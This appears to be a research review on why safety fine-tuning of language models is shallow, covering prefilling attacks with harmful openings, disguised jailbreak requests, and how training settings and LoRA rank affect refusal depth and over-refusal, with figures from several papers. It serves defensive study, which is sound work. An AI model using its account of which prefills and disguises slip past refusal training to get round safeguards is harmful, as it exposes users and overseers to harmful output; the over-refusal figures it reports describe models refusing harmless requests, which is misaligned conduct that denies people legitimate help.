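Bach, Nguyen and colleagues offer a competing account of the weakness in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (the AAAI 2026 version of *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*). They argue that safety training starts to change the model's preferences throughout the answer but does not finish changing them at later positions, where the training signal is weaker.

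Two proposed causes may explain why training changes mainly the first tokens. The first is that later tokens depend on a longer context, so their gradients pass through more complex attention computations and become diluted. The second is that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters that affect them receive gradients from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes only to its own term.

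Neither cause is convincing as stated. In a transformer, the loss at position 200 passes through the same number of layers as the loss at position 2, and attention connects distant tokens directly. The second cause is right that the hidden state at an early position affects every later prediction. But the same weights process every position, so there are no separate early parameters to receive the extra gradient. Bach and colleagues propose measuring the gradient's length at each position but report no values.

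They do report how the aligned model differs from its base model. The per-token KL divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 within 20 tokens. They also counted base-favored tokens, to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does.

| Context | Base-favored tokens, positions 0 to 2 | Base-favored tokens, positions 15 and later |
|---|---|---|
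| Harmful requests with adversarial openings | 45 | 35 |
| Harmless instructions | 30 | 25 |

The most frequent of these tokens was the end-of-text marker, followed by an opening bracket and line breaks.

Bach and colleagues treat base-favored tokens as a sign of incomplete learning, which is questionable. Probabilities add up to one, so when training raises the probability of some tokens it must lower that of others, and the lowered ones are base-favored by definition. A position that training left unchanged would have none. A higher count at the start and a lower count later are therefore what one would expect if training changed the start most. Bach and colleagues instead attribute the early count to competition between the two models' preferences and the late count to preferences left over from the base model, so they interpret the same measure in two different ways. The decline on harmless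 instructions is more informative because it adds to the evidence that part of the concentration at the start comes from learning to hold a conversation.

In both accounts, gradients at late tokens are weak, so the model's predictions there stay close to the base model's. The accounts differ when a late token is hard to predict. According to Lyu and colleagues, such a token should produce a large gradient regardless of position. If position itself were the cause, the gradient should still be weak.

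Existing evidence favors predictability over position as the explanation. In *ShallowDefend*, the divergence peaked around the model's written decision to comply or refuse, well after the first few tokens. Recovery examples also put an improbable token at a late position, where the refusal starts. When Qi and colleagues trained on them, the divergence at later tokens of harmful answers rose well above its previous level. Both experiments changed the data, so neither rules out a smaller effect of position, but they show that training can change the model's predictions at late positions when the tokens there are hard to predict.

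### When the opening settles the outcome

Many developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to refuse. The model writes its own answers, and a scorer rates each one as a whole. Young (2026) gives a separate explanation for this case in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*. Let hₜ be the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first t tokens. Young proves that the part of the gradient from position t equals the covariance between hₜ and the gradient of log p at that position. If the choice of token t doesn't affect the expected harm, the covariance is zero, so that position contributes nothing to the gradient.

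Young calls the average squared change in h caused by token t its harm information, Iₜ. The gradient from position t is at most proportional to √Iₜ. If the first k tokens completely determine whether an answer is harmful, Iₜ is zero at every later position. Young calls k the harm horizon.

For example, suppose a model starts to comply with 30% of harmful requests and refuses the rest. Of the answers that start to comply, 20% turn into a refusal at token 20, and the others become fully harmful. Expected harm is then 0.8 after a compliant first token and 0 after a refusal. This gives I₁ = 0.134 and I₂₀ = 0.048, so token 20 still provides a useful signal. If training then reduces compliant openings to 0.1% of answers, I₂₀ falls to 0.00016. The model now rarely produces the compliant openings it needs to learn to turn back, but if someone else supplied one, it would still give a fully harmful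 answer 80% of the time.

In this setting, once the model gets the first token right, later tokens provide no training signal, and extra steps do little to restore it. Young concludes that standard objectives "cannot produce deep alignment, regardless of optimization quality". That is too strong for real models, where the first tokens rarely fully determine whether the answer is harmful, so later positions still provide a weak signal. After five prefilled tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat still avoided a harmful result more than half the time.

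Every position uses the same weights, so training on the first tokens can also change predictions beyond the harm horizon. In an appendix, Young proves that this incidental change is uncorrelated with harm, and predicts that aligned models will differ from their base models at late positions without being any more likely to return to a refusal. A larger update could therefore raise the KL divergence at position 100 without making the model safer there.

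An experiment by Bach and colleagues suggests that some of the late differences between the aligned and base models are related to safety. They exaggerated the difference between the models during generation by lowering the scores of tokens the base model favored. After a four-token harmful opening, this cut the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 47.5% to 0.2%, an effect that differences unrelated to safety would be unlikely to produce. However, the two models still differ substantially at the fifth token, so the method may have worked mostly by triggering a refusal as soon as the opening ended. The result is therefore weaker evidence that differences at position 100 matter for safety.

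### Does more training reach further in practice?

In one comparison, Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for ten more epochs on a mix of harmless examples and 256 harmful requests paired with ordinary refusals. After a 25-token harmful opening, the model still failed to produce a refusal phrase 75.3% of the time. When they added harmful openings to the training data and kept the same settings, the failure rate was 3.8%. Extra steps on ordinary refusals evidently could not replace different data. But the model already refused well before this training, so it had little to learn from those refusals, and the experiment cannot show how larger updates would affect a base model.

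Long runs may change later tokens more with Adam than with the plain gradient descent the theorem assumes. Under plain gradient descent, steps shrink as the loss gradient shrinks. Adam divides by the recent size of the gradient, so once the model has learned the first tokens, the weaker gradients from later ones can still cause sizable updates if they are consistent. With default settings, though, Adam's average of squared gradients covers roughly the last thousand steps, so in a run of a few hundred steps the large early gradients still make later updates smaller. Even in a long run, the later tokens belong to refusals, so the model mainly gets better at writing the rest of a refusal.

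Some evidence suggests that the course of training affects how deep the change reaches. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages and measured how much less likely each token of an unsafe answer became. Over positions 20 to 100, the average drop in log-probability was 3.3 with baseline training and 9.0 with staged training, so a typical token in this range became about 27 times less likely with the baseline and about 8,100 times less likely with staging. Unlike KL divergence, this measure has a direction, so it shows that the models moved away from the unsafe text. The baseline drop also shows that ordinary training already reached these positions to some extent. The comparison does not establish whether staging helped through the order of the examples or through a larger total update.

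In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025), longer training often made models both more robust to attacks and less prone to over-refusal. The best balance of the two usually came at the end of training, although general capabilities declined. Greater robustness doesn't show how deep into the response the improvement reaches. Supervised training with augmented data changed later tokens more evenly than DPO did, but that comparison is between methods and data, not training lengths. None of these papers includes a direct test, which would mean training a base model on ordinary refusals at several learning rates and training lengths, then measuring how often it returns to a refusal after 5, 50 and 200 tokens of harmful text.

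## Which learning rate, batch size and training length make refusal generalize to new requests?

A higher learning rate or a longer run can help refusal generalize to harmful requests that the model never saw in training, because the weights move further. This can also make the model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The best setting therefore depends on whether researchers count those refusals as errors, and on whether the training data include harmless requests with helpful answers.

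### An early test in an artificial language

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) compared two learning rates on tiny language models with about three million weights. They invented a language so that they could control which requests were unsafe and which appeared in training.

They start from the idea that whether a request is unsafe depends on its task and object together. Designing a bicycle is harmless, and so is giving the history of bombs, but designing a bomb is not. In the artificial language, a request consists of two task symbols and a text of 15 to 25 symbols, which represents the object. Each task symbol stands for a rule that replaces every symbol of the text with another one, and the correct answer is the text after applying both rules. A grammar generates the texts, and some of its branches count as mostly safe and others as mostly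 dangerous. Of the ten task symbols in the safety data, two are unsafe with a text from the mostly safe branches and eight are unsafe with a text from the mostly dangerous ones, so the model has to consider task and text together.

The models first learned to carry out every task. Safety fine-tuning then taught them to answer unsafe requests with a row of identical "null" symbols, the equivalent of a refusal, and to keep answering safe requests correctly. Jain and colleagues tried three methods. Supervised fine-tuning only raises the probability of the right answer. Unlearning also lowers the probability of the wrong one, by minimizing:

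L = (loss on the right answer) − γ · (loss on the wrong answer)

where γ controls how hard the training pushes the model away from the wrong answer. Their version of DPO has a similar constant γ. For a safe request the wrong answer is the refusal, so unlearning and DPO penalize over-refusal directly.

Each run lasted 10,000 steps, with a learning rate that started at 0.0001 or 0.00001 and decreased along a cosine curve. All six models got at least 99.6% of the symbols right when refusing familiar unsafe requests, and at least 98.6% when answering safe ones.

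The harder tests used three kinds of disguised request. A mixed-task request combines a safe task with an unsafe one, like asking for both the history and the design of a bomb. A mixed-text request draws its text from both safe and dangerous branches, like asking how to design a bicycle and a bomb. An unfamiliar-task request uses one of two task symbols missing from the safety data. Each has the same rule as a symbol in the data, so only the form of the request is new, as when a harmful request is translated into a language that the safety data did not cover.

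The scores below give the percentage of symbols for which the model produced the compliant answer, so lower is safer.

| Method | Learning rate | Familiar unsafe | Mixed-task | Mixed-text | Unfamiliar-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.00001 | 72.8% | 92.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Supervised | 0.0001 | 51.6% | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 0.00001 | 40.7% | 56.1% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
| DPO | 0.0001 | 11.8% | 31.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
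| Unlearning | 0.00001 | 31.2% | 51.2% | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Unlearning | 0.0001 | 5.0% | 27.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |

The higher learning rate made the models safer on familiar and mixed-task requests. It did not help with mixed texts or unfamiliar tasks, where DPO and unlearning did slightly worse at the higher rate and supervised training failed completely at both rates. The unfamiliar tasks come closest to testing what this report calls generalization to new requests.

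Most of the improvement could instead be due to γ, the weight on pushing against wrong answers, which also differed between the runs. For each run, Jain and colleagues searched for constants that gave nearly perfect accuracy on both safe and unsafe requests. For unlearning, they ended up with a γ of 0.1 at the higher learning rate and 0.01 at the lower one. For DPO, the values were 0.01 and 0.002, so γ was five to ten times larger at the higher rate. Only the supervised rows change the learning rate alone, and there the improvement on mixed-task requests is just 4.4 percentage points.

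### Did the higher rate also reach later tokens?

In the first column of scores, the supervised model trained with the higher learning rate matched the refusal on 99.8% of symbols for familiar unsafe requests and the compliant answer on 51.6%. These scores add up to more than 100%, most likely because the scoring supplied the earlier symbols of the reference answer at every position. The model would then have been continuing a refusal when scored against the refusal, but would have been given a compliant beginning when scored against the compliant answer.

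If so, the column is in effect a prefilling test repeated at every position of the answer. A model that had learned to refuse only at the first symbol would comply on the other 19 symbols of a 20-symbol answer and score 95%. The supervised model scored 72.8% at the lower learning rate and 51.6% at the higher one, so its refusal reached beyond the first symbol at both rates, and further at the higher one. This would be direct evidence that a higher learning rate can increase token depth when the data stay the same.

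However, it comes from a tiny model with an unusually simple refusal in which every symbol is the same, so the model can learn one rule and apply it at every position. A real refusal contains different words at different positions, and most of them are easy to predict once the refusal has begun.

### What the learning rate changed inside the network

To see how the models told safe requests from unsafe ones, Jain and colleagues compared their activations, the numbers that a layer produces for a given input. They averaged the activations over many safe requests and over many unsafe ones, then measured for each request x:

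τ(x) = (distance from the unsafe average) − (distance from the safe average)

τ is positive for requests that the network treats as safe and negative for those it treats as unsafe. The gap between the two groups was widest in the later layers. It was wider after DPO and unlearning than after supervised training, and wider at the higher learning rate. Clustering the activations into two groups without safety labels also separated safe from unsafe requests more cleanly at the higher rate.

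The cause was the weight change, ΔW. Jain and colleagues split it into its independent directions and measured how strongly each one responded to different inputs. Unsafe requests produced a strong response along a few directions, while safe requests produced almost none. A higher learning rate sharpened this contrast. Longer training did too, with ΔW becoming steadily more specific to unsafe requests between steps 100 and 10,000.

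This specificity also explains why some disguised requests succeeded. Their activations were close to those of safe requests, so ΔW had little effect on them. A larger update that affects only the unsafe requests in the training data leaves the model's other behavior almost unchanged. The model stays useful on safe requests, but the update doesn't help when a harmful request looks different from the ones in training.

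They also tested the size of the update separately from the training that produced it. Starting from the weights before safety fine-tuning, they added a multiple of the learned change:

W_new = W_before + α · ΔW

The weight change from safety training is multiplied by α, so α = 1 gives the safety-trained model and α = 1.5 moves the weights 50% further in the same direction. With supervised fine-tuning, raising α above 1 made the model more resistant to disguised harmful requests, with little loss in performance on safe ones. DPO and unlearning did not show this benefit.

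Supervised training probably stopped before reaching the most robust point. Once the model is nearly certain of the right answers to its training examples, the loss has almost no gradient, even if moving further would help with other requests. The result supports the idea that a larger update can improve generalization, but it doesn't test the learning rate, because a higher rate can change the update's direction as well as its length, while α changes only the length.

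Jain and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on real models, using 500 safe and 500 unsafe instructions in ordinary English. Llama-2-7B-Chat and the chat version of Llama-3-8B separated the two groups internally more than their base models did. In Llama-2, moving further along ΔW widened the gap. The comparison does not test different learning rates, because it uses models that Meta had already trained and released. It also does not isolate the effect of safety training, because the chat models were trained to follow instructions as well.

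### A search over 108 settings

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison on a real model in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, to find suitable training settings before comparing ways of choosing safety data. They first fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on 52,000 general instructions, which produced a model that followed requests but had no safety training. They then trained all of its weights on 1,200 harmful requests with safe answers, many of which opened with phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't".

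The search covered every combination of:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.000001, 0.000002, 0.000005, 0.00001, 0.00002, 0.00005 |
| Epochs | 1, 2, 3 |
| Batch size on each of eight devices | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 |

That makes 6 × 3 × 6 = 108 runs. Li and colleagues scored each run on two collections of harmful requests, SALAD-Bench and S-Eval, using both plain requests and versions disguised with jailbreak techniques. For 60 of the runs, which excluded one batch size and the two highest learning rates, they also measured over-refusal by searching for refusal phrases in the responses to XSTest's 250 harmless requests.

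To rank these runs they combined safety and usefulness into one number, the F1 score:

F1 = 2RP / (R + P)

where R is 1 minus the average share of unsafe answers, and P is 1 minus the share of harmless requests that the model refused. The best score came from a learning rate of 0.000001, a batch size of 1 per device and two epochs. That rate is a tenth or less of the rates in many published recipes for full fine-tuning.

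The run with the highest F1 score is not necessarily the safest. Suppose one model gives unsafe answers to 20% of harmful requests and refuses 10% of harmless ones, while another gives unsafe answers to 5% and refuses 30%. The first scores higher, 0.85 to 0.81, even though it gives four times as many unsafe answers. A developer who cared more about harm would choose the second, and might prefer a higher learning rate.

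The best learning rate and batch size were both the smallest tested, so the true optimum could lie outside the grid, at an even lower rate. Li and colleagues report that the models performed consistently well across the 60 runs, which suggests that the best setting was only modestly better than its neighbors. Their tests scored complete answers with no prefilled text, so the search doesn't provide evidence about token depth.

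### Small batches or more steps?

The search cannot establish that small batches are better, because it fixed the number of examples and epochs. With 1,200 examples, a smaller batch means more updates:

| Batch size per device | Effective batch size | Steps per epoch | Steps in two epochs | Ceiling at a learning rate of 0.000001 | Learning rate that would match the winner's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
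| 1 | 8 | 150 | 300 | 0.0003 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 16 | 75 | 150 | 0.00015 | 0.000002 |
| 4 | 32 | 38 | 76 | 0.000076 | 0.0000039 |
| 8 | 64 | 19 | 38 | 0.000038 | 0.0000079 |
| 16 | 128 | 10 | 20 | 0.00002 | 0.000015 |
| 32 | 256 | 5 | 10 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |

The number of steps times the learning rate again limits how far the weights can move. A model trained with the largest batch size takes only ten steps in two epochs, so at a learning rate of 0.000001 it could fail to learn refusal simply because its weights have hardly moved.

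A fairer comparison would raise the learning rate as the batch grows, to keep the ceiling constant. The grid includes rates that roughly do this for the smaller batches, such as 0.000002 at batch size 2. The two largest batches would need rates of 0.000015 and 0.00003, but Li and colleagues did not measure over-refusal at any rate above 0.00001. At these two batch sizes, every two-epoch run in the F1 ranking therefore had a lower ceiling than the top-ranked run, and only a three-epoch run at batch size 16 could match it.

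Even matching the ceiling would not fully settle the question, because runs with larger batches probably come closer to it. A better test would keep the number of steps constant, retune the learning rate for each batch size, and use a dataset large enough that no run repeats examples. Runs with larger batches would then have the separate advantage of training on more examples, but a researcher could measure its effect by training again at the small batch size on the same larger dataset.

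For now, anyone training on a small dataset should check that the model has learned to refuse at all before drawing conclusions about generalization. With 1,200 refusals and an effective batch size of 256, for example, each epoch has only five updates.

### A higher rate and disguised requests

Two other experiments in the same paper allow a rough comparison of learning rates on disguised requests. Both trained all the weights of the same instruction-following Llama model for two epochs on random examples from TRIDENT-Core, a set of harmful requests with safe answers. One used the best settings from the search and 1,200 examples. The other used a learning rate ten times higher, a larger batch and 2,400 examples.

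| | Lower rate | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| Effective batch size | 8 | 32 |
| Examples | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| Steps | 300 | 150 |
| Ceiling | 0.0003 | 0.0015 |
| Unsafe answers, SALAD-Bench, plain | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| Unsafe answers, SALAD-Bench, disguised | 19.7% | 2.5% |
| Unsafe answers, S-Eval, plain | 8.0% | 3.3% |
| Unsafe answers, S-Eval, disguised | 24.3% | 10.0% |

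The model with the higher learning rate was safer on every test, and the largest difference was on the disguised requests in SALAD-Bench. It took half as many steps, so extra updates cannot be the reason, but it also trained on twice as much data (2,400 examples rather than 1,200), which could explain part of the difference. When Li and colleagues then trained with the same higher rate on all 26,000 examples, the share of unsafe answers to disguised SALAD-Bench requests fell only from 2.5% to 2.2%, so more data of this kind evidently helped little beyond 2,400 examples. It may have helped more between 1,200 and 2,400, so the comparison suggests that the higher learning rate improved safety but doesn't show by how much.

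The higher-rate model trained on 2,400 examples also refused 57.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest, as judged by another language model. There is no matching over-refusal figure for the lower-rate model. Still, a score that weights harm and over-refusal equally would heavily penalize a model that refuses this many harmless requests, which helps explain why the search favored small updates.

### Does longer training help?

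At a low learning rate, training for longer on more examples made the model safer, up to a point. Using the settings from the search, Li and colleagues trained on 600 to 1,800 examples from TRIDENT-Edge, a companion to TRIDENT-Core, for 150 to 450 steps. Unsafe answers to other requests from the same source fell from 2.75% to 0.70%, with most of the gain coming before 1,000 examples. Over-refusal stayed between 11.4% and 13.0%. The test included only familiar kinds of requests, so it doesn't show whether refusal generalizes to unfamiliar ones.

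The higher learning rate gave less room for improvement. Going from 2,400 examples to the full TRIDENT datasets multiplied the number of steps by about 8 for the Edge version and 11 for the Core version. Li and colleagues made this comparison on the Llama model and on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a base model from Alibaba:

| Model and data | Average unsafe rate, 2,400 examples | Average unsafe rate, full dataset | Average over-refusal, 2,400 examples | Average over-refusal, full dataset |
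|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Edge | 2.3% | 2.0% | 52.1% | 49.2% |
| Llama, Core | 3.1% | 2.5% | 47.8% | 50.7% |
| Qwen, Edge | 5.1% | 2.8% | 35.4% | 40.4% |
| Qwen, Core | 4.2% | 3.9% | 35.3% | 37.4% |

Safety improved in all four cases, mostly by less than one percentage point, and over-refusal rose in three of them. Each of these runs added new examples as well as more training steps. Repeating the same examples for more epochs would probably generalize less well, because the model could memorize them.

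The length and strength of supervised training matter differently when reinforcement learning follows. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights to reason about a request before answering it. They first fine-tuned it on about 3,600 examples of reasoning and answers that DeepSeek-R1 wrote in response to 1,000 harmful requests. They then used reinforcement learning on both harmful and harmless requests, with one reward for safe answers and another for useful ones.

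They compared two versions of the supervised stage. The heavy version used a learning rate of 0.0001 for six epochs, and the light version used 0.00003 for three. If both used a batch size of 16, the heavy version took about 1,350 steps and the light one 675, so the heavy version's ceiling was almost seven times higher. After reinforcement learning, the light version better balanced resisting attacks with answering harmless requests. It also allowed a wider range of balances, set by the proportion of harmful requests used in reinforcement learning.

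The explanation that Kim, Tajwar and colleagues give is that heavy training made the model's answers too uniform. Their reinforcement learning method has the model write eight answers to each request and compares the rewards within that group:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (the group's standard deviation)

If all eight answers are nearly the same, none is clearly better, so the model learns little from the comparison. A lightly trained model writes more varied answers. Some of these are both safe and useful, and reinforcement learning can make them more common.

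The experiment changed the learning rate and the number of epochs together, so it does not show which one mattered. It also measured the models only after the second stage, so a developer who stops after supervised training might need a stronger version than one who continues. When Kim, Tajwar and colleagues instead followed the light version with more supervised training on reasoning and answers from DeepSeek-R1, the models overfitted to familiar kinds of requests, and other training configurations did not fix this.

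### When to stop reinforcement learning

Too much reinforcement learning can also cause over-refusal. In *SAFETY INSTINCTS*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) strengthened refusal in four Llama and Qwen models that had already been through safety training. They had noticed that these models concentrated their next-token probability on fewer tokens when refusing than when giving harmful answers. They measured this with entropy, which is lower when probability is more concentrated. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average entropy was 0.48 for safe answers and 1.16 for harmful ones.

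SIRL rewards a model for low-entropy (confident) answers. The model's most confident answers to harmful requests tend to be refusals, so the reward makes refusals more common without anyone labeling answers as safe or unsafe. After 30 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001 and a batch size of 512, the average attack success rate (ASR) over 20 jailbreak methods fell from 15.7% to 0.9% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 17.2% to 0.1% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

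Shen and colleagues planned runs of 50 steps but report results from step 30, because further training improved safety only marginally and increased the risk of over-refusal. The models' math scores rose at first and then declined, partly because the models occasionally refused harmless questions. The best stopping point was between steps 20 and 30 for all four models.

That number is specific to this method and batch size, and 30 steps at a batch size of 512 already cover about 15,000 requests. The direction of the effect follows from the reward, which contains nothing that favors answering a harmless question over confidently refusing it. The only restraint is a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions. Changing the strength of this penalty had much the same effect as changing the length of training:

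| Penalty strength | Average ASR | Effect on general ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.3% | Fell by 5.6 points on a reasoning test and 3.7 on a programming test |
| 0.001 | 0.9% | Maintained |
| 0.005 | 1.7% | Best of the four |
| 0.01 | 6.4% | No loss reported |

A weak penalty let the model move further from its starting point than a strong one did. Fewer attacks worked, which made the model slightly safer, but it was also noticeably less capable.

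In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, longer training often reduced over-refusal while making models more robust. The paper used a different training objective, so a stopping point that works for one method may be much too early for another.

### Why the best learning rates differ

Jain and colleagues found stronger refusal at a learning rate of 0.0001 than at 0.00001, whereas 0.000001 worked best in the grid search. These results conflict less than they appear to, because Jain and colleagues trained their tiny models for 10,000 steps. Even the lower of their two rates therefore gave a ceiling of 0.1, more than 300 times that of the best run in the grid search. Small models also usually tolerate higher learning rates than large ones, so neither experiment's learning rate can simply be used in the other.

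The training data explain more of the difference. The artificial-language models were trained to answer safe requests throughout safety fine-tuning, including requests that combined a safe task with a dangerous text. They still answered such requests almost perfectly at both learning rates. In the grid search, all 1,200 examples were harmful requests with safe answers, so the data included no requests that the model should not refuse.

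Suppose that training raises a model's refusal score by d on a plain harmful request, 0.5d on a disguised one and 0.4d on a harmless lookalike, and that the model refuses when the score exceeds 1.

| Size of the update, d | Plain harmful request | Disguised harmful request | Harmless lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| 2.2 | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |
| 3.0 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

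Only updates between 2 and 2.5 give the right result for all three. If harmless examples in the training data cut the effect on lookalikes from 0.4d to 0.1d, the range becomes 2 to 10. The learning rate that caused over-refusal before would then be acceptable, and the developer could use a larger update to cover more disguised requests.

Li and colleagues' next step fits this account. Their final dataset combined 1,200 harmful requests with 1,200 harmless ones that sound dangerous, each with a helpful answer. After tuning the settings again for this mixture, they chose a learning rate of 0.00001, ten times the rate selected by the grid search. The ceiling rose only fivefold because they also raised the effective batch size to 32.

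They also trained the Llama model at this higher learning rate on only the 2,400 harmful requests. That model gave unsafe answers 2.1% of the time on average and refused 56.5% of harmless requests. With the mixture, these figures were 4.4% and 27.7%. The harmless examples improved the trade-off but didn't remove it, because they roughly halved over-refusal while roughly doubling the rate of unsafe answers.

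In the artificial language, a higher learning rate did not help with unfamiliar tasks, but the rough comparison on Llama suggests that it helps with disguised requests. The results may differ because of the type of disguise. Many jailbreaks in S-Eval leave the harmful request in plain words and wrap it in something harmless, such as a science-fiction story whose characters discuss how to forge identity documents. These resemble the mixed-task requests, on which the higher rate did help. Translating a request into a language missing from the safety data removes the familiar wording, so a larger update that depends on that wording would not help.

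## Does a higher LoRA rank make safety training deeper or broader?

A higher LoRA rank lets training change each weight matrix in more independent directions, but the available experiments give little evidence that this makes refusals reach more tokens or cover more kinds of request. Rank 1, the lowest possible, is enough to teach some models to refuse plainly worded harmful requests. In one experiment with harmful training data, the lowest rank changed the model's behavior most broadly.

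### Rank 1 is enough for plain harmful requests

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained three models that had learned to reason step by step from the output of DeepSeek-R1: two Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion weights, and a Llama model with 8 billion. Safety training often makes such models worse at reasoning, an effect called the "safety tax".

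Each training example consisted of a harmful request, the one-line thought "I should not answer this question!" and a refusal. Full fine-tuning ran for 5 epochs and LoRA training for 10. The LoRA runs usually used rank 1, with adapters only in the MLP layers, the parts of the network that process each token separately. After every epoch, Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested the models on 310 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and on math, science and programming problems.

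Full fine-tuning and LoRA made the models about equally safe. Full fine-tuning reduced their reasoning scores, while LoRA kept them close to the original level. After LoRA training, however, the 14-billion-parameter model got slightly worse at programming and the 7-billion-parameter model improved.

On the 14-billion-parameter model, rank 1 had the best Pareto frontier on competition mathematics and the best or nearly the best on science questions. A rank's Pareto frontier is the set of checkpoints that no other checkpoint at that rank beats on both safety and reasoning.

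Full fine-tuning reached similar safety through a very different change in the weights. Its stable rank was about 40 to 100 in most layers. The stable rank of a matrix M with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … is:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The ordinary rank counts every direction with a nonzero singular value, however small. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 of 1 has an ordinary rank of 100 but a stable rank of only 1.99, because one direction is much stronger than the rest. If all 100 values were equal, both ranks would be 100.

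The formula also means that the strongest direction accounts for 2.5% of the full update's squared size at a stable rank of 40, and 1% at a stable rank of 100. The best rank-1 approximation of the update would keep only that share, so rank-1 training evidently found a different solution rather than a compressed version of the same one.

However, the damage to reasoning may have come from other training settings rather than high rank. Both methods used a learning rate of 0.00005, which is high for full fine-tuning but fairly low for LoRA. A lower learning rate might have reduced the damage from full fine-tuning without any limit on rank. LoRA also trained for twice as many epochs, and its listed batch size was half as large for the two smaller models, a difference that can itself bias such comparisons.

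### Where the adapter goes

Rank matters less than which layers the adapter is in. Rank-1 adapters in the MLP layers alone did about as well as those in both the MLP and attention layers.

Each MLP layer in these models has three weight matrices. The up projection enlarges the hidden state, the gate projection scales each of the resulting numbers, and the down projection shrinks the result back to the original size. Xue and Mirzasoleiman got the best balance by training only the up projection, which often matched training all three and did better on programming. Training only the gate or only the down projection gave worse results.

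They then restricted training to 16 of the model's 48 layers. Training layers 17 to 32 worked best. It matched training all layers on mathematics and science and fell only slightly behind on programming, while training layers 5 to 20 or 25 to 40 did noticeably worse. The up projection in this model is a 13,824 by 5,120 matrix, so a rank-1 adapter for it has 18,944 trainable numbers. The adapters for 16 layers together have about 303,000, or roughly 0.002% of the model's weights.

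### What the rank-1 result leaves open

Xue and Mirzasoleiman excluded jailbreaks, arguing that defending against them takes more than safety fine-tuning. They also did not measure token depth. Their result therefore shows only that rank 1 is enough for ordinary refusal.

The training data may also have made the task unusually simple. Every answer began with the same thought, so the first-token targets had a stable rank of 1. More varied refusals might need more directions.

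Low rank does not by itself prevent a deep change, however. Let x be a layer's input at some position in the answer, a the single row of the adapter's A matrix and b the single column of its B matrix. A rank-1 adapter then adds this to the layer's output:

change = α · (a · x) · b

A rank-1 adapter always changes the output along b, but the strength of the change depends on a · x, which differs from position to position. If the input at late positions carries the information about harm that Zhang, Estornell and colleagues detected with an inserted marker, the adapter could use it to push the model toward refusal at any depth in the response. Refusal data without harmful openings provide little training signal for learning this.

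### Why extra rank could damage other skills

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain their result with a linear regression model. A single matrix W starts out perfect at a base skill, such as reasoning, and then trains on a safety task. The inputs for the two tasks lie in separate directions, apart from a little noise. With Θ for the matrix that solves the safety task, the training loss is:

L = s² · ‖(W on the safety directions) − Θ‖² + σ² · ‖W on all other directions‖²

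Here s is the strength of the safety signal, and σ is the much smaller strength of the noise. The first term falls as the model learns the safety task. The second falls as the model stops responding to noise, but the base skill's directions are among those that carry noise in the safety data. Full fine-tuning to convergence reduces both terms to zero, which erases the base skill completely.

LoRA can change only r directions. If the safety task needs q of them, training uses q to learn it and has r − q left over. The only way to reduce the loss further is to erase the strongest directions of the base skill. Up to small terms that vanish with the noise, the damage is:

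loss on the base skill ≤ C · (r − q) / d

where d is the stable rank of the matrix for the base skill and C is the loss of a model that always outputs zero. Suppose the safety task needs one direction, and compare two base skills, one that uses 100 equally strong directions and one that uses 10:

| LoRA rank | Excess rank | Base skill lost, 100 directions | Base skill lost, 10 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
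| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 3 | 3% | 30% |
| 8 | 7 | 7% | 70% |
| 16 | 15 | 15% | 100% |

Too low a rank also limits how much the safety loss can fall. The loss is at least C · (1 − r/d′), where d′ is the stable rank of the safety task. If that task needed ten equally important directions, a rank-1 adapter would leave at least 90% of the loss. LoRA therefore works best when the new task is simple and the existing skill is complex. In simulations with a safety task of stable rank 1.2, no LoRA rank gave good results on both tasks when the base skill also had a stable rank of 1.2. A narrow range of LoRA ranks worked when the base skill's stable rank was 15.5, and a wide range worked when it was 118.5.

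The theory describes only the end point of training. Since the noise is weak, gradient descent would erase the base skill much more slowly than it learns the safety task. Extra rank might therefore do little harm in a run that stops after a few epochs, so the effect of rank probably depends on the number of steps. The model also has no sequence of tokens, so it has no token depth.

### Instruction-tuned models give conflicting results

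To test the prediction that LoRA helps less when the skill to preserve is simpler, Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which follows instructions but has no special training in reasoning. LoRA no longer gave a good balance between refusing harmful requests and performing well on language-understanding tasks. They suggest that following instructions uses fewer dimensions than reasoning. This is plausible, but they did not measure how many dimensions either skill uses, and the model was also much smaller than the other three.

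Results for larger instruction-tuned models point the other way. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues trained three of them on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers. Their adapters had rank 8. Unlike Xue and Mirzasoleiman, they tested the models on jailbreaks, using collections separate from the training data:

| Model | Training | Jailbreak ASR, WildJailbreak | Jailbreak ASR, SG-Bench | General knowledge | Mathematics |
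|---|---|---|---|---|---|
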